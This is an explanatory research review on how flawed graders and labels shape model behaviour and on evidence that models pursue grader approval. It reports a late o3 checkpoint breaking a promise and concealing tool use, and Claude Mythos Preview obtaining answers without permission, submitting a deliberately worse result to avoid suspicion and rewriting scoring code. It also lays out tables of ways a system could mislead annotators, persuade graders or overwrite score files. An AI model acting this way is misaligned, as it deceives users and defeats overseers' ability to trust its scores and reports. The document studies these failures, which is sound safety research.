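| The grader's error | Share of the effect that carries over |
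|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary formula | 0.01 |
| Rejects correct answers on a random half of each category | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers more often than other judges do | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that judges in general accept | 0.26 |
| Rejects the same correct answers as a real judge | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers in certain categories | 0.77 to 0.87 |

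An error in labels or grading carries over into what the model learns when the model can recognize the error from the question or from the form of its own answer. The ideal calculation also rewards a system for predicting this kind of error.

However, Llama did not learn to reproduce its judge's individual verdicts. One strict judge, based on OLMo 2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained with this judge refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% on present-day ones. The reward probably explains why. Abstaining earns 0.5, while answering earns an average of 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones. A model that can tell only which category a question belongs to should therefore always abstain on former states and always answer on present-day ones. Llama came close to this policy, which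 is the best one for a system that knows only how often the judge rejects answers in each category.

Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to doubt the same answers. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, depending on the model. The trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they knew.

Answer keys can cause similar losses. On one dataset, grading against the key marked 37% to 39% of correct answers wrong because their wording didn't match its short reference answers. These errors occurred across all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions. In four of six runs, Qwen learned to answer "I don't know" to every question.

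Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no outside knowledge. It rewarded a model for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 samples had agreed on before training, and for abstaining when there was none. On average, this worked about as well as the answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. It did worse for Qwen on one dataset where the model was overconfident. There, answers that 20 to 25 samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time.

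The main experiments penalized models for drifting from their original behavior, and the finding that single mistakes don't spread may depend on that penalty. In two runs without it, training with a lenient judge cut Llama's accuracy on new questions from 75% to 39%. The experiments also covered only short factual answers, and repeated runs sometimes gave very different refusal rates.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

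A capable system might correct its supervisor's mistakes instead of copying them. Researchers study this with weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model (the student) learns from a weaker one's labels (the teacher's). The teacher stands in for people who supervise a system that knows more than they do. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that students could outperform their teachers but still did worse than students trained on true labels. In 2026, researchers looked more closely at which errors the student inherits.

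Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for students whose predictions are a linear function of their labels. In the simplest case, the teacher's error e divides into a part that the student can represent, e₁, and a part that it can't, e₂. Then

teacher's squared error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's squared error = A + ‖e₁‖²

where A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student copies e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats its teacher when ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can represent the larger part of the teachers' error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression: the teacher's errors pass one-to-one into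 what the student learns and are suppressed elsewhere.

These formulas are only a guide for language models, which are not linear learners. If the same principle holds for them, a stronger student has a smaller A but can represent more of its teacher's mistakes, including those that depend on what the teacher believes.

Li and Cai also show that developers can't always tell from unlabeled data which errors a student will inherit. Disagreements between teachers reveal how their errors differ, but not an error they all share. A limited number of verified labels can supply the missing information.

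Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from a teacher model's activations, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. They trained the network on verified labels from a related dataset, then kept only the teacher's labels that it rated highest. In one test, the teacher was a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 43.1% on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and the student was a 13-billion-parameter model.

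| What the student trained on | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% |
| A random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% |
| Labels that two weak teachers agreed on | 76.7% |
| Labels that the network rated highest | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

The random selection gives the best evidence about inherited errors. A student that faithfully copied this teacher would have fallen toward 43%, but this one improved slightly, so it must have relied mostly on what it already knew, at least during its limited training. The filtered labels give less evidence about whether a student follows the labels or the facts. With another teacher, 98% of the labels that the network kept for this kind of question were correct, so either kind of student would have given nearly the same answers. The filter also worked less well when the new task had a different format from the one it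 was trained on.

Developers can also put a model of the annotators into the training calculation itself. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, assume that each label comes either from the model's own predictions or from a random guess:

P(label is y) = β × P(model answers y) + (1 − β) / K

Here K is the number of options and β is the annotator's reliability, which training estimates without using any true labels. With four options and β = 0.1, the formula gives every label a probability between 0.225 and 0.325, whatever the model predicts. A label from that annotator therefore has little influence on the model. With β = 0.9, the range is 0.025 to 0.925. On three crowdsourced datasets with annotators of very uneven quality, this method beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average.

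This training relies on a rule about how annotators label, but keeps that rule separate from the model's answers. When an annotator guesses, the rule can account for the label without changing the model's answer. The rule protects less against a misconception that all the annotators share, because their agreement would make them look reliable.

### Faulty grading of reasoning

When a model has to work out an answer instead of choosing from a list, a wrong label does the most harm if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with half of the labels wrong. At first, its most common answers became more accurate on both correctly labeled and mislabeled problems. Yang and colleagues attribute this to skills learned from the correct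 labels, which also help on the mislabeled problems. Later, accuracy on the mislabeled problems fell behind, so training can improve accuracy at first and then begin to fit the wrong labels.

One remedy for wrong labels replaces a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and has become more frequent. When half the labels were wrong answers that the model was unlikely to give, this raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. The gains were also substantial when the wrong labels were answers the model did give. But the method can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

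*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a program that checked models' answers to sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The result was similar when the program rejected correct answers that used a certain formula notation. The models learned to avoid the notation and kept improving at arithmetic.

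Accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm. When the program accepted near misses, the models learned to get close, and by about step 50 it was accepting almost everything they wrote. Training then did little to make them exact. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy stopped rising too early. When the word was "python", they wrote something resembling computer code and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, since accuracy could collapse completely even if the program accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

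False rejections were much less harmful here than in Yue and Vance's experiments, probably because the models could avoid them by changing their notation and still give the right sum. When a question was about a former state, as in Yue and Vance's experiments, a model could avoid rejection only by answering "I don't know" for half a point.

### Which errors favor which rule

An error in labeling or grading encourages a model to learn how answers are labeled, rather than which answers are true, when the model can predict the error and score higher by departing from the truth. Popular misconceptions usually meet both conditions. They affect many related questions, annotators and judges often share them, and a pretrained model has read the false answers often enough to produce them. A grader's preference for long answers is also easy to learn, because the model can lengthen its answer to any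 question.

When labels contain typing errors or a grader judges single answers arbitrarily, giving the true answer is still the best general rule for a model to learn, although the model may memorize some of these mistakes. When a grader rejects a particular notation, the model changes how it writes, but its answers don't become less true. The total number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how they affect what the model learns.

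These studies measure the rules models follow when answering, and those rules can change without a model's goal changing. The instructions in Yue and Vance's experiments never mentioned a judge, and Llama only needed to associate former states with "I don't know" to refuse as it did. A model that aimed for the judge's approval might have refused the same questions, and so might a model that aimed for the truth but had come to distrust its own answers about former states.

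## Evidence on whether models act on beliefs about their grader

If a model aims for its grader's approval, changing what it believes the grader approves of should change what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested this on several models, including unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They measure how reward-seeking a model is by how strongly its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

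### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest test is to write the grader's preference into the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this and found it unreliable, because a capable model may recognize the conflict as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so, which means its apparent loyalty to users depended on a belief about the grader.

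The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs through further training. They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) more than for-loops. A language model then expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers trained the model under test to predict the text of these documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no such behavior to copy.

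Changing a model's belief about what its grader prefers is not enough to show that it acts on that belief, because it may infer that users prefer the same thing. A model made a similar inference in a preliminary experiment. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned of a fictional European law that favored comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and wrote comprehensions.

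To avoid this problem, the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. In the first set, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second, the preferences are swapped. The measurement is

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. A general tendency to write comprehensions appears in both copies, so it cancels out. To average over several features, the researchers converted each rate to log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't fall or rise much further.

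They also used two other features of code, the type of quotation mark and the way of handling errors. None of the three features has a correct option. They set the grader against OpenAI's leadership as well as users and, as a control, against the fictional European law.

### Models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. In the training examples, the model sided with its assigned authority in a conflict, and its reasoning had been rewritten to present this as its own aim. The conflicts did not involve the three coding features.

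On short Python problems, every version followed the authority it had learned to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader's preference by 81 percentage points. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions also followed their own authorities on three other coding tests, but the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader on all three.

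Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to that version of the model, not to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and the training shifted it toward users on all four tests, though usually not far enough. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that comparisons between versions of one model are more trustworthy than any single gap. The researchers also acknowledge that brief training on examples probably instills surface patterns, which may be easier to detect than a motive formed over long reinforcement learning.

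### The o3 results

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities and every feature, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests.

Averaged over the 14 tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other authorities (users, leadership and European law) grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The researchers estimated the probability of growth at 1.000, to three decimal places, for each comparison. The gaps among the other three changed much less, so training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general. The growth was uneven across tests, and on one that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the probability that the grader's advantage over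 users had grown was only 0.171.

The researchers next tested a higher-stakes choice. The model needs a tool to finish a coding task, but the supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, those preferences are swapped. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with each rate based on about 300 attempts.

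| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already expected this, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they all discuss honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a compliance report, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late.

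In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user.

### Other explanations for the growth

The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often while it worked. On ten of the tests, among attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Better recall could widen the gap even if the model were no more inclined to satisfy its grader, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts that recalled a preference correctly. The probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997 for every pair that included the grader. However, the filter kept at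 most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on those ten tests, which weakens this check. Longer reasoning and the log-odds scale did not explain the growth either.

Two other explanations are harder to exclude for the coding features. First, the models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. In another selected transcript, the late checkpoint remembered that the grader liked single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double quotes. A model that remembers only the grader's preference follows it without knowingly choosing the grader over the leadership.

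Second, some documents present the grader's preferred style as a sign of expertise, so a model that wanted to write good code might treat the grader as a knowledgeable reviewer. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this with a grader whose preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but they had not run the test. A question-answering system trying to give true answers could similarly take a grader's preference as evidence about the right answer. The promise experiment is less open to this explanation, because a grader that rewards breaking promises gives no evidence that the promise was kept.

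### Models trained to reward-hack

Redwood Research supplied two more models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed automatic tests, and both had learned to change the tests. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favor on comprehensions, across the three other authorities.

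| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood separately noticed that its gpt-oss-120b model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which agrees with these measurements. The comparison for Kimi may understate the effect, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership.

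These results suggest that training on one kind of cheating strengthened a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards, not just a narrow habit. The documents never mentioned changing tests, and a habit of changing tests would not make a model switch between loops and comprehensions to suit its grader.

### Written and unwritten reasoning about graders

Models sometimes write that they are trying to satisfy a grader. On prompts designed to bring this out, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote this in 30% to 32% of transcripts. The grader seemed to be the main reason for their final action in 39% to 42%. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but a note attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint openly disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

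These rates did not clearly rise between the two checkpoints. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflicting preferences in the prompt, the early checkpoint often followed the grader more than the late one did. They think the late checkpoint spends more time reasoning about what a test is for, which makes its answers harder to interpret. They also found that it generally follows instructions less reliably. Their prompts gave unstable results on the released model GPT-5.5 too. It favored the grader over users by 40 points and over leadership by 19, but when the prompt included a short label hinting at a hidden task, it favored users over the grader by 5 points and leadership over the grader by 9. The claim that reward-seeking grew during o3's training therefore depends mainly on the document method.

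A model can also represent a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a training task in which the model had to avoid macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and added an unused variable indicating that it hadn't. A tool that turns the model's activations into text described a trick to fool a checker, although the model had written nothing about one. Anthropic did not test whether this representation affected the output. Højmark and colleagues cite a later Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

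### Where the results apply

The o3 checkpoints come from a single training run, had no safety training and were never released. They show what reinforcement learning can produce, but not how the released o3 behaves. The results for the original gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, show that a released model can also favor what it believes the grader will reward.

Nearly all the tests are short coding tasks, which often contain clear signs of what a grader will check. The researchers expect reward-seeking to depend on context. For example, in ordinary conversation a model might rely on habits that please users, and it might think about graders only when it writes code. None of the main experiments tested models on graded factual questions, where an accuracy goal would matter most directly.

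The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights, because both change their behavior when the grader's preferences change. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary what the model believes approval leads to.

A small gap would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before models reliably used the new beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that implanting beliefs with the same kind of training did not stop reward hacking from making a model misaligned more broadly. Shallow beliefs would tend to hide reward-seeking, so shallowness is a poor explanation for the large gaps in the o3 and gpt-oss-120b experiments.

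### A deliberately worse answer and an altered score

Anthropic's system card also describes cases in which nobody had implanted a belief. The company used another Claude model to screen 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it flagged.

In one case, Mythos Preview had to learn from some data and submit predictions for other data. It obtained the correct values without permission and used them to prepare several submissions. The best had almost no error, but the model reasoned that this "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so it submitted a version with an error of 0.89, which still easily passed. Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because the model's stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to appear less capable. In a later report that covers Mythos 5.1,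 Anthropic says its monitoring found no sandbagging.

This case fits a goal of approval from a person who might review the work. It also fits a goal about the stored score, which was pass or fail, because the model may have wanted to protect its pass from a reviewer who could cancel it. It does not fit a goal of matching the labels as closely as possible or of getting the lowest error into the log, because the model had a closer match and rejected it. The labels were the true values, so a goal of giving true answers would have favored the same submission as a goal of matching the labels.

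An earlier version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a numerical question. It submitted that answer but widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. The answer matched the label, but the interval overstated the model's uncertainty.

In two of the other reviewed transcripts, Mythos Preview altered the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. This fits a goal about the stored score or the scoring program's verdict, since the change affected both. A goal of giving true answers or matching labels doesn't explain it, because even wrong submissions would have received perfect scores. NIST, the US standards agency, quotes a similar observation by METR, a group that tests AI models, that models modified tests or scoring code to raise their scores.

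But the same review also describes four transcripts in which Mythos Preview found a way to cheat and chose not to use it, in some cases accepting a score of zero. A fixed goal of raising the stored score does not explain both the cheating and the restraint. The model may have mixed motives, or it may have expected a reviewer to object in some cases but not others.

A model that finds an answer key isn't necessarily trying to match labels. CAISI, the NIST center that evaluates AI models, discovered that agents had found a solution accidentally left in a task's configuration file. The solution was correct and would pass the check, so using it would help a model whether it was aiming for true answers, matching labels, grader approval or a high stored score.

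### Which targets the evidence separates

The table shows whether each result distinguishes the two targets in a pair. For the altered scoring system, "approval" means the program's verdict. For the deliberately worse answer, it means a possible human reviewer's approval.

| Result | Truth or label | Truth or approval | Truth or stored score | Label or approval | Label or stored score | Approval or stored score |
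|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding style (o3, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Broken promises and false reports (o3) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deliberately worse answer (Mythos Preview) | No | Yes | Only for the pass-or-fail score | Yes | Only for the pass-or-fail score | Only for the logged error |
| Altered scoring system (Mythos Preview) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

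The coding-style experiments separate the grader's preferences from those of users and developers. They don't separate any of these pairs, because no coding style is true or false and there is no answer key. The honesty experiments separate truth from both approval and the stored score, but the statements they test are promises and reports, not answers to factual questions. They don't separate approval from the stored score, because the grader in the documents both judges the work and assigns the reward.

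Four pairs therefore have no experiment that separates them: truth and label match, label match and approval, label match and the stored score, and approval and the stored score. The two incidents are relevant to some of these pairs, but each shows only what a model did once or twice, with no copy of the model that held a different belief for comparison.

A question-answering version of Højmark and colleagues' method could separate all six pairs. Researchers would train three copies of a model on documents about a quiz that asks which of four islands is largest. In these documents, the answer key, the judge and the scoring software each make mistakes by following a different rule. One picks the island with the longest name, another the northernmost and the third the one that comes first alphabetically. The software stores full marks for its own choice, whatever the judge decides. The rules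 rotate among the key, judge and software from one copy of the model to the next.

| | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key lists | Longest name | Northernmost | First alphabetically |
| Judge accepts | Northernmost | First alphabetically | Longest name |
| Software stores full marks for | First alphabetically | Longest name | Northernmost |

The test would use islands that the documents never mention together, such as Cuba, Great Britain, Iceland and New Guinea. Of these, New Guinea is the largest, Great Britain has the longest name, Iceland is farthest north and Cuba comes first alphabetically. The three copies would answer as follows.

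| Target | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | New Guinea | New Guinea | New Guinea |
| Label match | Great Britain | Iceland | Cuba |
| Approval | Iceland | Cuba | Great Britain |
| Stored score | Cuba | Great Britain | Iceland |

A model that simply tended to give long names would answer "Great Britain" in all three copies. That answer would match each of the last three targets exactly once, so the tendency would not favor any of them over the others.

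The documents would have to state plainly that the key, the judge and the software are wrong, so that the model doesn't treat their choices as evidence about geography. The researchers would also need to ask each copy, outside the quiz, which island is really the largest and which rule belongs to the key, the judge and the software. The copies might not recall all three rules. In one of Højmark and colleagues' experiments with two competing sets of documents, a model recalled one authority's preference only 27% of the time, although it recalled that preference perfectly after training on that set alone. If three rules proved too many, the researchers could implant and test them in pairs.

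## What each target would lead a system to do

In the island quiz, a system's answers would reveal its target. Many systems can also search for information, run programs and send messages, and their target would affect how they use these abilities.

### Which variables a target gives a reason to control

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the utility (whatever the agent is trying to increase), and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow shows that one thing directly affects another.

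Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a rule for diagrams with one decision. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if a route of this kind exists:

decision → … → X → … → utility

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system can't change those. The designers could remove the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but the change would no longer affect the reward.

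A route through a diagram doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because one variable may have no effect on the next. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule incentives out. The diagrams also can't show how strong an incentive is.

To apply the rule to accuracy goals, suppose a system answers a question about a future event. An annotator later records the outcome as a label, and a grader who can see the label judges the answer. The table shows what the system could have an incentive to control, assuming its actions can affect everything in the first column.

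| Variable | Truth | Label match | Approval | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The annotator's belief about the event | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The grader's belief about the answer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The stored number | No | No | No | Yes |

A system has reasons to interfere at more points when its target is further along the chain. If the grader has no label to consult, a system that targets approval or the stored score has no reason to influence the annotator's belief.

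With a fixed answer key, the event and the label are both settled before the system answers, so its decision can't affect them. If a program grades the answer by comparing strings, it has no beliefs for the system to change. The system could only alter the stored score or exploit faults in the checking program. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses separate diagrams for the case where the labels are independent of the answers and the case where the answers can affect the outcome.

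### Will the library's website go down?

Suppose someone asks a system on Monday whether a town library's website will go down before Friday. The system's best guess is "yes". On Friday, an annotator checks the site's status page and records what happened. A grader reads this record and the system's explanation, then accepts or rejects the answer. Software then stores a 1 or a 0.

The system could answer at once or study the site's maintenance notes first. It could answer "yes" and flood the site with traffic to cause an outage. It could post a false outage notice on the status page to mislead the annotator, or try to persuade the grader that a slow page counts as an outage. It could also give its best guess and overwrite the entry in the score file.

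The table gives the chance that each action satisfies each target. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Truth | Label match | Approval | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Study first | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Bring about the event | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mislead the annotator | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Persuade the grader | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
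| Overwrite the entry | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

A system that aimed only for true answers would take down the website to make its answer true. If it aimed only to match the label, it would mislead the annotator, and if it aimed only for approval, it would persuade the grader. A system that aimed only for a high stored score would overwrite the stored value.

Some of these preferences depend on small differences in success rates. If an engineer audits the score file and changes more than about 3% of the altered 1s to 0s, overwriting works less than 96% of the time, and a system that wants a high stored score would do better by persuading the grader. It would then behave like a system that wants approval. The table also leaves out all other motives. A system that also cared about the library's users might settle for studying, which does better than answering immediately for all four targets.

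Suppose the question is whether a certain 500-digit number has exactly two prime factors. Nothing the system does can change the number's factors, so trying to make its answer true is no better than answering at once. The other rows stay the same if an annotator still writes the label afterwards and a grader still reads the explanation.

If the annotator wrote the label beforehand and a program compares the answer with it, misleading the annotator and persuading the grader also stop working. A forecasting question can have a fixed answer key too, provided the event is over and the system has had no access to the outcome. The next table shows the best action in each case and its chance of success.

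| Question and grading | Truth | Label match | Approval | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, labeled and judged afterwards | Bring about the event (0.98) | Mislead the annotator (0.97) | Persuade the grader (0.96) | Overwrite the entry (0.99) |
| Mathematics, labeled and judged afterwards | Study (0.85) | Mislead the annotator (0.97) | Persuade the grader (0.96) | Overwrite the entry (0.99) |
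| Mathematics, fixed key | Study (0.85) | Study (0.83) | Study (0.81) | Overwrite the entry (0.99) |
| Mathematics, fixed key, score file out of reach | Study (0.85) | Study (0.83) | Study (0.81) | Study (0.81) |

The system must also be unable to edit the file containing the answer key. Otherwise, it could get the program's approval by replacing the label with its own answer. This would satisfy a goal of matching the label if the goal concerns what the file now contains, but not if it concerns what the annotator wrote.

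### Making an answer true

Taking down a website makes the answer "yes" true, even though it is a strange way to pursue truth. Philosophers have found a similar problem in theories that treat accuracy as the fundamental good that beliefs can have. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a case devised by Hilary Greaves. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she believes to degree *x* that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5*x*.

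Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth (1 or 0). If Emily is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten others has an even chance of coming out. Her best option is to believe to degree 0.5 that each will come out, which gives an error of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she convinces herself that nobody is in front of her, that belief has an error of 1, but all ten children come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total error is 1. Under some other measures of accuracy, she does no better by denying what she sees, but Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a similar case for any measure.

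They reply that we should judge a belief differently from the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when the list says butter, his shopping is mistaken, but if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, her record is mistaken. Beliefs are like the detective's record, so Emily's denial is a bad belief even though adopting it makes her more accurate overall.

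Konek and Levinstein accept that adopting this belief is Emily's best act if accuracy is all she wants. An accuracy goal for a question-answering system raises the same issue, because it works like the shopping list. If the system's answer is "yes" and the website is still working, the system can remove the mismatch by changing its answer or by attacking the website. A narrower goal of saying what would happen without the system's interference would avoid this problem, because attacking the website would then be no better than answering at once.

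A system can also make its answer true without access to the website, because people act on forecasts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company fails.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyze forecasts that affect their own outcomes. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability then becomes

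f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the AI's score is

2 × (probability it gave to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an expert who can't affect the outcome gets the highest expected score by reporting what she believes. These are the expected scores for the newspaper's AI.

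| Published probability of a run | Actual probability afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%. It overstates the risk by about 5 percentage points, but it makes a run almost certain, so the outcome is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposes a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can audit the expert.

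A self-fulfilling forecast doesn't prove that a system has an accuracy goal. Suppose the newspaper's AI replaces each forecast with the frequency of runs that followed it. If the forecast starts at 70%, the frequency is 71.8%, and repeated updates bring the forecast to 90%. If it starts at 50%, it falls to 47.6% and eventually to 10%. The AI never compares the two outcomes or prefers either. A predictor that foresaw these updates could go through the same steps internally before publishing anything. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) similarly notes that an AI without situational awareness could produce a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

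An AI that only updates on past frequencies stops at an honest forecast, while one that chooses forecasts for their expected score goes on to forecast 100%. Developers might not notice either problem from the AI's record because, as King and Mertens (2023) observe, it is difficult to fault a true prediction.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because officials respond by preventing the cases, which would have occurred if the forecast had been 50% or lower.

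Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct, because the forecasts affect cases only through the officials' decision. But ordinary scoring rules can still reward a false answer. Suppose a forecaster is sure what will happen with distancing but not what will happen without it. By exaggerating the danger of not distancing, the forecaster can get officials to choose distancing, so the outcome tests only the forecast it was sure about.

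### This answer, this episode or every future answer

An accuracy goal can concern only the current answer, all the answers in the current episode, or every answer the system will ever give. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. Redwood Research points out that an episode need not be one conversation. If developers ask a model to check its own work and they score that check separately, the check is a new episode. Work from several transcripts can also share one reward, which makes it a single episode.

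The more answers a goal covers, the more a system can gain from preparation. Suppose a system that aims for a high stored score could spend one turn breaking into the score file. It would give up its current answer, which had a 0.81 chance of earning a 1, but raise the chance for each later answer from 0.81 to 0.99.

| What the goal covers | Later answers that count | Expected gain from the break-in |
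|---|---|---|
| This answer | 0 | −0.81 |
| An episode of 4 answers | 3 | −0.27 |
| An episode of 20 answers | 19 | +2.61 |
| A million future answers | 1,000,000 | about +180,000 |

The same reasoning applies to a system that aims for truth and could spend a turn acquiring sensors or computers. If its goal is broad enough, it also has a reason to influence which questions people ask. It could increase the number of true answers by getting people to ask many easy questions, or the proportion by getting them to stop asking hard ones.

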